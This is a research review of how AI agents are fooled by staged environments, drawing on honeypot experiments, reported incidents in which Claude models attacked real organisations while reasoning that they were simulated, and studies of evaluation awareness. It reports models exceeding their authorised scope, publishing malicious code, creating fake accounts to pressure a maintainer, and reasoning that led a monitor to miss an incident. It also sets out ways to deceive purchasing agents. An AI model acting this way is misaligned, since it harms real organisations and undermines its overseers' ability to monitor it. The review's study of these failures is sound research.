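With all nine traps in place, GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached no objective in a combined 40 runs, while GLM-5.3 succeeded in 2 of 10, Opus in 3 of 10 and GPT-6 Astra in 8 of 10. The traps lengthened Astra's runs from 9 minutes to 81 and cut the number of objectives it completed by more than half. Tracebit concludes that more capable models are harder to deceive.

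Tracebit's November follow-up, *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, complicates that conclusion. Six of the models ran inside a modified copy of ARTEX. They reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs without traps and 11 of 59 with all nine traps. Astra, the most resistant model in October, succeeded in none of its ten runs with traps. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but the software that directs a model seems to affect how well the model handles a staged environment.

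Tracebit has a commercial interest in these results, and each combination of model and traps had only about ten runs. Attacks that needed more than the two-hour limit also counted as failures. But the October comparison excluded runs that ended in refusals or provider blocks, so shutdowns like those the July texts caused can't explain the improvement.

The test site was staged, and the company that the agents attacked did not exist. According to Tracebit, each environment has about 300 resources and needs a coherent story about what the business does, who has access and where it keeps valuable data. The most complex version imitates a pharmaceutical company. Even so, some agents realised that the cloud system was fake.

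### An intruder that attacked itself

*ARTEX, go hack yourself* (Joensen, November 2026) describes how a decoy set up by the Danish security firm Baldur fooled an AI agent. Joensen ran the agent, ARTEX, on GLM-5.3 and gave it Baldur's website as the target. Baldur had created an internet address that looked like one of its administration servers but led all visitors back to their own computers. ARTEX found the address and started building tools to scan it, so it was attacking the machine it ran on.

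ARTEX was doing its assigned job but was mistaken about whose computer it had found. Nobody instructed it to attack itself, although Landymore (2026) writes in the headline of *You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That's Terrorizing the World Right Now* that researchers "told it to hack itself". The address counts as a decoy because Baldur gained from the time and money that ARTEX wasted on it.

Baldur then tried to take control of ARTEX. It planted what looked like a careless developer's note on its website. The note contained an encrypted key and described a script for unlocking it, but the script would have given Baldur access to the attacker's system. ARTEX downloaded the script, read it, considered whether it was a trap and refused to run it.

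Joensen changed the server's replies so that ARTEX received error messages suggesting an ordinary technical fault, and several harmless responses before the hostile one. Eventually ARTEX stopped inspecting what the server sent before running it, which gave Baldur access to the part of the system where ARTEX kept its operator's passwords and keys.

The key and the technical fault were made up. The series of harmless replies also resembles the military tactic of conditioning. Joensen describes the bait as prompt injection, but the note was addressed to Baldur's administrators and contained no instructions for ARTEX. ARTEX pursued the key because it looks for keys.

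ARTEX's first precaution, reading the script before running it, was sound, and a careful programmer would do the same. But Baldur controlled the server, which could send a harmless script for ARTEX to inspect and a hostile one later. When a staged environment reacts to its target, a check covers only the copy the agent checked, so an agent that downloads the script again has to check it again.

The Hacker News points out that this was a single documented run with one model. The same article describes a larger test by NebuSec, a security company that built decoy web services and sent ARTEX to attack them. In 33 of 36 runs against the first six decoys, ARTEX executed NebuSec's code while performing routine tasks, such as copying a software project or loading a backup. This is repackaging, because the hostile code looked like ordinary material that an intruder would want to examine.

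NebuSec also planted eight direct prompt injections in the decoys. ARTEX downloaded seven of them and obeyed none, but it still ran hostile code when doing so seemed to be part of its task. NebuSec chose the scenarios and gave its two models different tasks, so 33 of 36 isn't an estimate of how often such decoys would work against criminals.

### What the agent knows from elsewhere

A staged environment can only control what the agent observes after it arrives. One of the scripted attackers in *Perry* already knew the network's layout. In the copy of Equifax, layered decoys delayed an attacker without this knowledge by 49% and the informed attacker by about 2.5%. The informed attacker touched the decoys only after it had taken all the data.

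Singer and colleagues then leaked a false map of the network to the informed attacker. This slowed the attacker by an average of 54.5% in a different network, modelled on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline. The defender had to falsify both what the attacker knew in advance and what it would see on arrival.

Deceiving a target is difficult when the deceiver doesn't know what the target knows. *Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested this in conversations between two language models, an attacker and a defender. For example, the attacker might know that an employee named Diana works in the operations division and want to learn her department and team. The defender has to give a false answer that doesn't contradict anything the attacker already knows, without being told what that is. The attacker can ask questions it already knows the answers to, and it ends the conversation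 if it loses trust in the defender.

When the attacker had some prior knowledge, Gemini 3 Pro fooled it in 34% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 27%. Less than half the time, Gemini worked out what the attacker knew. After special training, a much smaller model, Qwen3-14B, did 8 percentage points better than Gemini. Xiao and colleagues told their attackers to keep a trust score and lower it after contradictions or evasive answers, so an ordinary agent would probably be less vigilant. Even so, a few facts from outside the conversation made the attacker much harder to deceive.

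A purchasing agent could have similar facts. Its owner might store last year's delivery records in a database that Orison can't reach, or the model might have learned in training that a certifying body uses a different address. Either could reveal that the environment is staged, even if everything else in it is consistent.

### Would a hostile stage fool an honest agent?

All of these intruders had hostile tasks, so the experiments don't directly measure how an agent buying brackets or booking a flight would respond to a staged environment. Some of the findings should still apply, because the same models do both kinds of work and learn about their surroundings in the same way. A purchasing agent that gets matching answers from three false records is in much the same position as ARTEX when its attack works on the copy.

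Authorised security testing is an intermediate case, since the agent attacks systems with their owner's permission. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) shows that a malicious server can hijack such an agent and give the server's operator access to the tester's computers. Its experiments used planted commands, so they tell us more about whether agents obey commands than about whether they can be made to believe something false. The later NebuSec result suggests that some newer agents are better at resisting planted commands than at avoiding being fooled by a plausible situation.

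How well a staged environment fools an agent depends a lot on the agent's goal. An intruder explores widely and looks for passwords, weaknesses and neglected files, so a defender can leave decoys almost anywhere. In Tracebit's November test, agents touched a decoy in all 59 runs with traps. A purchasing agent may open only a dozen pages and would miss most of these decoys. But Orison can predict what a buyer will look at, such as prices, certificates and delivery dates, and needs to falsify only those.

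The goals also differ. In the terms American planners use, a defender only has to create doubt, because the defense succeeds if the intruder fails for any reason, including confusion, delay or giving up. Orison usually has to create false certainty, because it needs the agent to reach one particular conclusion and then place an order.

The large falls in attack success are therefore a poor guide to how often Orison would get its order. A closer comparison is how often ARTEX reported fake secrets as genuine, because that required it to accept a specific falsehood. It did so on a quarter of the tasks (30 of 120). The figure for a purchasing agent could easily be higher, because most suppliers' websites are honest and the agent has little reason to doubt them. An intruder has good reason to expect traps, and the attackers in that experiment also had instructions to be sceptical.

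An agent's permissions affect both how easily it can be fooled and how much damage follows. Roh and colleagues cut their attackers off from the internet and disabled ARTEX's web search, so the attackers had almost no way to check the staged environment against the outside world. Many honest agents can search the web, read company records or ask their user. They can also do more damage if they are fooled, because they may hold their user's passwords and be able to spend money. An intruder that falls for a decoy mostly wastes its operator's time, unless the decoy contains hostile code.

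The cost of staging an environment seems at first to favour the honest agent. Planning the lures for one application cost Roh and colleagues about $2.00 to $2.40 and took 7 to 16 minutes, but they had its source code and could run an exact copy. Orison has no copy of the certifying body's register or the buyer's delivery logs. Large staged environments are also expensive. Singer and colleagues estimate that repeating their main set of experiments on an emulated organisation with 10,000 computers would cost $50,594 in cloud computing.

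Fully staged environments will probably become easier to build. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck et al., 2026) notes that defenders increasingly use language models to simulate honeypots, which lets an intruder interact with a convincing system at little risk to the real one. A dishonest supplier could use the same method to fake a certificate register or a customer service desk, generating answers as the agent asks for them. Each answer would still have to agree with the earlier ones and with anything the agent already knew.

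A deceiver may need to stage only as much as the agent will check. Zychlinski's cloaking server diverts AI agents to a separate page, much as Roh and colleagues' router diverts intruders to a copy. The server controls only one website, so an agent could expose the deception by looking at another. But two models in *ScamWorld* never looked beyond a suspected scammer's site, so one false website covered everything they checked.

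## Do agents notice that an environment is staged, and what do they do then?

ARTEX mistook planted secrets for genuine ones and reported them. An agent can also make the opposite mistake. In 2026, two AI models broke into real organisations' systems while reasoning that the internet around them was simulated.

An agent that avoids mistaking staged environments for real ones may become more likely to dismiss real environments as staged. A purchasing agent that distrusts every certificate register will never fall for Orison's copy, but it will also reject the genuine register that lists Brindle. To find out whether an agent can tell staged from real, a tester has to show it both and count its mistakes on each, but experimenters often count only one kind of mistake.

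### Teaching an agent to recognise honeypots

*Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) gives attacking agents the knowledge that specialists use to recognise honeypots. A language model chooses from a fixed set of probes, ordinary programs run them, and the model then classifies each service as real, absent or a honeypot. The honeypots imitated a remote login service and several kinds of industrial equipment, such as fuel tank gauges.

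The researchers compared two versions of the agent, using the same three models, probes and targets. One version received only the raw results of each probe. The other also received notes that pointed out known signs of a honeypot, and a rule for classifying what it found. The agents identified 189 of 1,008 honeypots (19%) without the notes and rule, and 979 (97%) with them.

Both versions received the telltale signs in nearly all their results, so the agents without notes mostly had the evidence but didn't recognise it. Gemma 4, one of the three models, identified all 48 false login services without help but none of the 288 false industrial services. Its training data probably contained far more about login services.

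Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that "framing, not evidence" limits detection, but their notes went beyond framing and nearly gave the models the answers. All the honeypots were well-known public programs with documented flaws, and the notes described those flaws. The experiment shows that models can apply such knowledge, not that they would recognise a custom-built staged environment, such as the working copies that Roh and colleagues made.

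The notes reduced both kinds of error on the login service, the only service for which the researchers also had a genuine version. With the notes, the agents identified 141 of 144 false login services, compared with 98 without them. They wrongly called the genuine service a honeypot in 1 of 142 verdicts with the notes, compared with 7 without them.

The experiment included no genuine industrial equipment, so an agent that called every industrial service a honeypot would have scored perfectly on that part. The same agent would do badly on the real internet. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an estimate that about one in five apparent industrial systems there is a honeypot or otherwise anomalous, so the agent would wrongly dismiss the other four.

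Some agents found signs of a honeypot without any notes. One noticed that a login service accepted nonsensical usernames. Another was suspicious of a web page because it had last changed in 1993 and gave the current date as July 2026, which the agent called a future date. The 1993 date was a useful clue, but July 2026 was probably the date of the test, which a model can mistake for a fake date because its knowledge stops at the end of its training.

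A honeypot can also work on an agent that never judges whether the system is staged. PentestGPT, an older attack program tested for comparison, gave a verdict based on actual contact for only 38% of the honeypots. It usually got stuck sending messages that the fake industrial equipment didn't answer. In 115 cases, it reported findings about services it had never reached.

*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) contrasts agents, which can weigh the signs of deception and decide that a target isn't worth more effort, with fixed attack scripts, which may continue with a false target once they have selected it. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), Xie and colleagues have built attacking agents that can skip suspected honeypots.

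### Agents that name a trap and take it anyway

Suspicion doesn't always change what an agent does. *Hacking the Hackers* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026) tested 21 models on 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as file listings and server logs. The models marked which lines they would attack and which looked like traps. They chose to attack the planted traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human security testers in an earlier study.

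When a model's reasoning mentioned a suspected trap, the model still fell for it 73.4% of the time and correctly avoided it only 20% of the time. Prinos and colleagues at the security company Horizon3.ai call this the recognition–action gap. Models that recognised more traps were no better at avoiding them. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98% of its reasoning and fell for 73% of traps, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned one in 10% and fell for 68%.

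Some of the company's own examples suggest that the model recognised one trap and missed another, rather than acting against its own judgement. Kimi K2.5 correctly identified two lines as bait, then attacked a different planted line that it considered a serious target. Similarly, in the experiment by Roh and colleagues, ARTEX dismissed a planted administrator password as a decoy because the password didn't work. It then reported a secret key from the same file as genuine, whereas a person who had found one fake there would probably distrust the rest of the file.

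In other cases, attacking a suspected trap may have been reasonable. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that a server's reported software was absurdly old, considered that it might be a honeypot, and judged it "worth probing" anyway. The blogger hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model answered in a single turn, with no tools or memory. A model lost nothing by touching a trap, whereas a real intruder might set off an alarm.

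The models also found more of the real weaknesses than the human testers did, marking 77.6% of them compared with 44%. The models attacked traps at almost the same rate as real weaknesses (78.5%), and the human testers attacked traps only slightly less often than real weaknesses (37%). Much of the gap in attacks on traps may reflect the models' readiness to attack anything promising, rather than greater gullibility.

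A live attack may give different results from a questionnaire, because suspicion takes up time during an attack. hrbrmstr notes that in a separate study by Tracebit, telling AI attackers, including Opus 4.7, that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a similar effect in an earlier study of 130 professional security testers. Those who knew that deception was possible made less progress, even when they couldn't identify the decoys.

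Rouxii's agents acted on their suspicions more often when they had the notes. After a warning that honeypots were present, agents with the notes switched from attacking a target to avoiding it in 40.1% of cases, versus 23.0% without them. They still recommended attacking 21% of the services they had identified as honeypots. But Rouxii lets its agents sabotage honeypots, so these recommendations aren't evidence that the honeypots fooled them.

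An agent's memory can also lead it to fall for a trap it has recognized. *Ces agents IA repèrent le piège… puis tombent quand même dedans* (Adrien, 2026) describes *Emergence World*, an experiment in which researchers ran eight small virtual worlds for 16 days. Each world had ten agents that could use tools, talk to one another and store memories. The researchers hid malicious instructions in content, introduced false information, and exposed agents' private memories to other agents. None of the eight worlds withstood all three attacks.

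Some agents recognised that content was dangerous and warned their neighbours, yet sometimes went on interacting with it. Some malicious instructions ended up in the agents' memories, and in one case agents visited a harmful address about 46 hours after the attack. Someone checking right after the attack could have concluded that the danger had passed. In every world where the researchers introduced false information, some agents acted on it or published it before checking it.

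Adrien doesn't report how often agents ignored their own warnings, and the researchers designed the worlds to expose weaknesses. An agent can make the delayed visit without ignoring a danger it has in mind. It may recognise a bad address on Monday, store the address without the warning, and find only the address on Wednesday.

### Real systems taken for a simulation

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. It found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and it found a fourth incident in August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, examines the first three in depth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

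In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a mistake in setting up the test environment. The prompts didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

The models received a false account of their situation from a source they had good reason to trust. This had nearly the same effect as a deception, though it wasn't one because nobody meant to mislead them.

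In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 found login details that gave it internet access. After many hours of trying, it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside computers installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new software. One company's login details leaked to Mythos 5, which used them to enter the company's live database.

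Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that these systems were real. It noted that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", then decided in its next step that the internet was probably simulated. When the security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

Anthropic measured this bias by showing each result from the run, in isolation, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly drew that conclusion in 1% of its actions, described the result as part of the simulation in 72%, and ignored the question in 27%.

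The comparison probably exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the copies had to answer a question that the original could ignore. Anthropic also doesn't report how the copies would have judged simulated results. If they tended to call everything real, the 79% would be weak evidence that they can tell the difference.

The bias grew as the run continued. Anthropic went back to many points in the transcript and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The figure fell to about 15% by its 250th action and was close to zero when Mythos 5 published the package.

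The software condensed the transcript twice to save space. Acknowledgements fell to almost nothing after the first time, then rose to about 40% after the second. What an agent retains from its earlier work may therefore strongly affect whether it thinks its surroundings are real.

An unreleased research model made the same error after trying harder to avoid it. The test environment automatically shut down the model's target after 24 hours, and the model reached the public internet while looking for it. The model then used about 50,000 tokens investigating whether this internet was real. Some evidence pointed to a simulation, such as replies that arrived implausibly fast. The model considered that it might be inside a sealed replica with a future date, much as the agent in *Rouxii* had found July 2026 suspicious.

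The model wrongly decided that the internet was a replica. It read 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw each item alone read 66% that way. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. In the original run, it then mistook neighbouring computers for other contestants' targets and broke into one.

The model stopped when it recognised the name of a real company, but this may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts.

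In the remaining two incidents, the models were mistaken about what they had permission to do. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. The model knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 likewise treated outsiders' computers as part of the exercise and never called them simulated.

Further proof that the company was real made little difference to Opus 4.7. In replays, it took some action against the company's site about 69% of the time, and about 67% when Anthropic added a record showing that the business was years old. A notice prohibiting access lowered the figure to about 23%. Tests that measure only whether an agent knows its surroundings are real would miss this kind of mistake.

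### Did the models believe it?

In July, Anthropic said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based only on Claude's stated beliefs.

Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and varied the evidence that the target was real. With stronger evidence, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that the target might be real rose from 11% to about 88%. But it still went ahead with the plan about 45% of the time, roughly the same rate as before.

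Under the working definition, an agent believes something only if the belief shows in its actions as well as its reasoning. Mythos 5 reasoned as if the internet were simulated, but changing its view of the evidence hardly changed what it did. This suggests that its reasoning about a simulation was at least partly an excuse for something it was going to do anyway.

The belief still had some effect. When Anthropic added a line saying that the target was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. A reminder to stay within the assigned task stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier. Mythos 5 seems to have continued partly because of what it had just been doing.

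The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar mismatch after a separate incident in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in this case the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. AISI (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, although no real-world harm resulted.

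*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for treating the people it targeted as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5.

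Anthropic found no single cause. One possible cause is that many of its training environments are simulated, so a model that is unsure may lean towards thinking it is in a simulation. In one training task, Mythos 5 noted that buying a ticket with a colleague's credit card might be financial misuse, then went ahead because it believed, correctly, that it was in a sandbox. A purchasing agent with the same habit would misuse a real card if it guessed wrong even once.

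### Safety tests are staged too

An evaluator who builds a simulated company to see how an agent behaves wants the agent to believe the company is real. If the agent suspects a test, it may behave differently than it would in a real company. Researchers call a model's belief that it is being tested "evaluation awareness" and measure it from what the model writes or from its internal activity.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43% of transcripts from its automated behavioural audits, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation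 awareness*).

The two rates for Mythos 5.2 measure different things. AISI's rate covers cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test. For Anthropic's rate, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test was connected to a specific choice or action.

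Neither rate shows that the model can tell a test from reality, because that also depends on how often it suspects a test during ordinary jobs, which tests alone can't measure. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 96 of 100 tests. If it also suspects one in 96 of 100 ordinary jobs, its suspicion is no evidence that it is being tested. If it suspects one in only 5 of 100 ordinary jobs, and tests and jobs are equally common, its suspicion is correct about 95% of the time.

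Mythos 5 wrongly called its surroundings simulated throughout most of the original incident. It also called them simulated in many of Anthropic's later replications, which were simulated.

It is also unclear how suspicion affects behaviour. One worry is that models behave better when they think someone is testing them. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in recreations of the July incidents. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of being tested. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little information about whether awareness improves or worsens the model's behaviour, or by how much.

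Anthropic's replications suggest that agents behave worse when they think an environment is staged. An automated auditor gave models an impossible hacking exercise on a simulated internet and tried to elicit harmful actions. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In all the harmful runs, the model regarded at least part of its surroundings as fake. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it believed the computers were real but the people were bots or actors.

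These models were right that nobody could get hurt, which makes their behaviour harder to judge. Anthropic suggests that the models may have noticed signs of a simulation, such as messages from "people" that sounded written by a language model. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem. The July incidents support this recommendation, because Mythos 5 had used the same justification for acting against real organisations.

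### Convincing an agent that the real thing is fake

Convincing an agent that a real environment is staged takes a deceiver less work than building a convincing fake. Orison would have to forge several sets of matching records to create a false environment for the purchasing agent, but it needs only a believable claim that some of the real environment is fake to make the agent dismiss it.

The claim that an environment is simulated can also survive contrary evidence. A staged register fails if the agent notices a wrong date, but an agent that believes it is in a simulation can treat every convincing detail as a sign that the simulation is well made. When Mythos 5 found real internet addresses, it concluded that it was in "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

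Wartime deceivers used the same idea. When Garbo called the Normandy landings a diversion, he was repackaging something that the Germans could already see.

Orison could do this in two ways. It could describe Brindle's entry in the certificate register as leftover test data, so that the agent discards the best evidence against Orison's story. Or it could present the whole purchase as a trial run, so that the agent checks less carefully and spends more freely. The cover story in the espionage campaign was related to the second approach, since it presented attacks on real organisations as authorised testing.

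Tracebit stopped nearly every attack with a forged security report that listed real targets as decoys. This is the best evidence that such a false claim can work. The attackers found the report in the environment, so the claim did not have to come from their instructions.

Those agents were intruders, however, and a purchasing agent is less likely to expect fakes. Mythos 5 and the research model got the idea of a simulation from their instructions, and the exercise they started in really was simulated. A stranger's web page would have less authority than those instructions. Apparently no one has published a test of whether such a page can persuade an agent doing honest work that real records are fake.

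An agent that mistakes a real environment for a simulated one may also mislead whoever is checking it. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript and found that it would probably have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. Similarly, a manager who reads the purchasing agent's note that Brindle's certificate is "test data" may see no reason to look it up.

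## Do the rules of thumb of military deceivers hold for AI agents?

The 2012 edition of the American manual on deception, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, has an appendix of 11 maxims that military intelligence analysts drew from past operations, game theory and social science. Some are advice to planners, such as starting early and arranging for feedback. Others are claims about how a target will react, which can serve as predictions about AI agents. The relevant experiments weren't designed to test these predictions, so the verdicts in this section are interpretations.

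### Is it easier to reinforce a belief than to change it?

Magruder's principle holds that it is generally easier to maintain a target's existing belief than to give it a new one. In 1944 the Germans prepared their winter offensive in the Ardennes under the code name "Watch on the Rhine", which sounded defensive and so matched what the Americans already expected them to do.

Many of a language model's beliefs come from training. Researchers test how firm these beliefs are by showing the model a document that contradicts something it learned. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) notes that the results seem inconsistent, with models keeping what they learned in some studies and adopting the document's claim in others.

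Some models are less likely to accept a false answer after giving their own, according to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026). The study asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and gave them one sentence asserting a false answer to each. When the sentence came with the question, the models adopted the false answer between about 85% (Llama 4 Maverick) and 99% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the time. When the models answered by themselves first, Claude's rate fell to 85% and GPT-5.5's fell from 98% to 84%. In that condition, Claude switched to the false answer on 95% of questions about obscure subjects but only 72% of those about famous ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash still switched almost every time.

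The later message also included a warning that a new source disagreed, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, the results support Magruder's principle for most models that have committed to an answer. They give it little support for a model that has only one document to rely on, because such a model changes its answer so readily that reinforcing its belief could hardly be easier than changing it.

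Two reviews of earlier experiments also support the principle. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that a model is more likely to keep a wrong answer if that answer appears anywhere in the text it reads. *MillStone* (2025) summarises tests in which plausible falsehoods close to a model's own knowledge confused it more than blatant errors did. The clearest example from an agent at work is Claude Mythos 5, which started from the false statement that it had no internet access and kept explaining away signs of a real network.

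The purchasing agent probably learned nothing about Brindle or Orison in training, so Orison has no specific belief to build on. It could create one early by getting a favourable note into the agent's memory, but an early lie may not last. In Zhu and colleagues' study of deep-research agents, false documents worked about twice as often when introduced just before the agent wrote its report as at the start.

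An agent that is hard to deceive may be just as hard to correct, so resistance to a false claim isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often models changed an answer when someone contradicted it. In half of the questions, the model had been wrong and the suggestion was right. Claude Opus 5 changed its answer 21% of the time when the user contradicted it, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the contradiction came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still changed its answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

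How firmly a model holds its beliefs also depends on its instructions, more than it would for a general. Jeripity Venkata told the same five models to answer from their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini then adopted the false answer only 6% to 12% of the time, but Llama still did so 51% and DeepSeek V3 71% of the time. The instruction would do little to protect the purchasing agent, which has no knowledge of its own about this month's certificates.

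### Do more sources make deception harder?

Jones' dilemma is that deception generally gets harder as the target gains sources it can check, but more convincing as the deceiver controls more of those sources. The British committee that ran Germany's spies in Britain benefited from controlling nearly all of them.

Three independent sources that are each wrong 10% of the time would all be wrong about Orison's certificate in 0.1% of cases. If there is also a 5% chance that one deceiver controls all three and makes them lie, the chance that all three are wrong rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, roughly 50 times as high.

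Seven more sources that the same deceiver can reach would lower this only to 5.0%, because they protect only against honest mistakes. The agent can see whether the sources agree, but not whether they are wrong. If the question is whether Orison is certified, three agreeing sources are wrong about 0.14% of the time without the deceiver and 6.9% of the time with the 5% risk of deception. Adding one source that the deceiver can't reach would help more than adding any number of sources within its reach.

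Language models often count sources badly. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models by asking them to judge 80 false claims about invented people, reported by invented news outlets. The table gives the share of claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Ten identical copies | Three differently worded reports | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
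|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models, Llama and phi4, treated reprints as confirmation, even with a note telling them not to. Gemini Pro accepted claims more often with three copies than with one report, though that difference could be due to chance. It accepted every claim when the wording differed. Orison could get the same effect by having a language model reword its trade review for three websites.

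Gemini Pro overcorrected in response to the note. It accepted none of the claims, but if three copies count as one report, it should have accepted about 64%, as it did with one report. It also rejected true claims about invented people.

More agreement sometimes reduced acceptance. Llama and phi4 accepted a report less often when given ten copies than when given three, although some of phi4's drop came from answers that exceeded the length limit. Crediting the three identical reports to Reuters, AP and the BBC lowered acceptance from 90% to 55% for phi4 and from 76% to 50% for Gemini Pro. Metales and colleagues suggest that identical text from rival agencies may seem suspicious.

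Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of the number of sources separately from the effect of repetition. They showed 13 openly available models conflicting tables about fictional people, places and products. The models chose a government agency's table over a social media user's. When a second user's table repeated the first user's claim, all 13 switched to the users' version. They also switched when the same user's table appeared twice. But when a single table carried both users' names, the models still chose the agency's version. Repeating the text changed their answers far more than adding a source did. The models were answering multiple-choice questions with no room to reason, so a current agent might do better.

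Research agents needed less repetition. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, one false document led to a false conclusion in 54.7% of reports, compared with 61.0% for three documents and 58.3% for five. For Gemini Deep Research, however, the rate rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three and then levelled off. The high rates for a single document fit another military maxim, that people draw conclusions from too few observations.

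Tests on small models and Gemini Deep Research therefore support the prediction that a lie is more believable when the deceiver controls more sources, but tests on the other research agents give it little support. The prediction that uncontrolled sources make deception harder remains untested, because none of these studies varied the number of honest sources while keeping the lie the same. Shah and Ozgur's results are discouraging, because their agents accepted the planted article even though they could reach all the true ones, which can help only if an agent opens them.

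### Do small changes go unnoticed?

The Joint Chiefs base conditioning on the observation that people often miss small changes, even when the total change is large. Orison could raise the price of its brackets by 2% with each monthly order. After 24 increases the price would be 61% higher, but an agent that sees only the previous invoice would never see a rise of more than 2%. The agent would miss the total increase because it can't see the older invoices, and a short program that stored the first price would remove this weakness.

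An agent's views can shift during a long session. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. Afterwards, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9%. When the researchers tested actions, both models changed about 40% of their choices. In a related test of one-sided persuasion, stated positions shifted in the early rounds, while actions kept shifting as the conversation grew longer.

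This is weak evidence for conditioning. The models' opponents argued openly, and the researchers didn't compare ten rounds of argument with the same arguments in one message. Some changes of mind may also have been reasonable. *BeliefShift* (2026) is a benchmark meant to distinguish revisions based on evidence from drift under conversational pressure.

There is also evidence against the idea that small departures keep adding up. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models strayed from their users' original instructions over many turns. The drift levelled off, and reminders reduced it. A deceiver who kept pushing in one direction might get a different result.

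Detectors can miss slow changes. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), which used simulated robots rather than language models, detectors never reacted to drift below a certain strength. At one moderate strength, a hopping robot fell over after an average of 25 steps, but the detectors needed about 50 steps of data to raise an alarm. A monitor that watches for a suspicious trend in a purchasing agent's orders could also be too slow.

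*Boiling the Frog* (2026) applies gradual change to AI agents by leading them towards an unsafe result in small steps. It counts a failure only if the agent leaves a file in a harmful state specified beforehand, so it measures what the agent does rather than what it says, as military planners would want. To test whether gradual change works better, an experimenter would ask some agents for the change in small steps and others for all of it at once. Without that comparison, conditioning is plausible but untested. ARTEX stopped inspecting what it ran after Baldur's series of harmless replies, but that was a single case.

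### Does effort make evidence convincing?

The Joint Chiefs advise making the enemy work to find false evidence, because an army that announces its plans arouses suspicion. For the same reason, an army camouflages a dummy tank, and Orison might put its copied register a few links deep.

The closest test on language models gives the maxim little support. Shapira and colleagues gave models the same false answer either through a lookup tool that the model called or from a user who said the tool had returned it. Most models changed their answers at nearly the same rate in both cases, so fetching the evidence themselves added little. However, a single tool call takes hardly any effort and involves no sense of having uncovered a secret.

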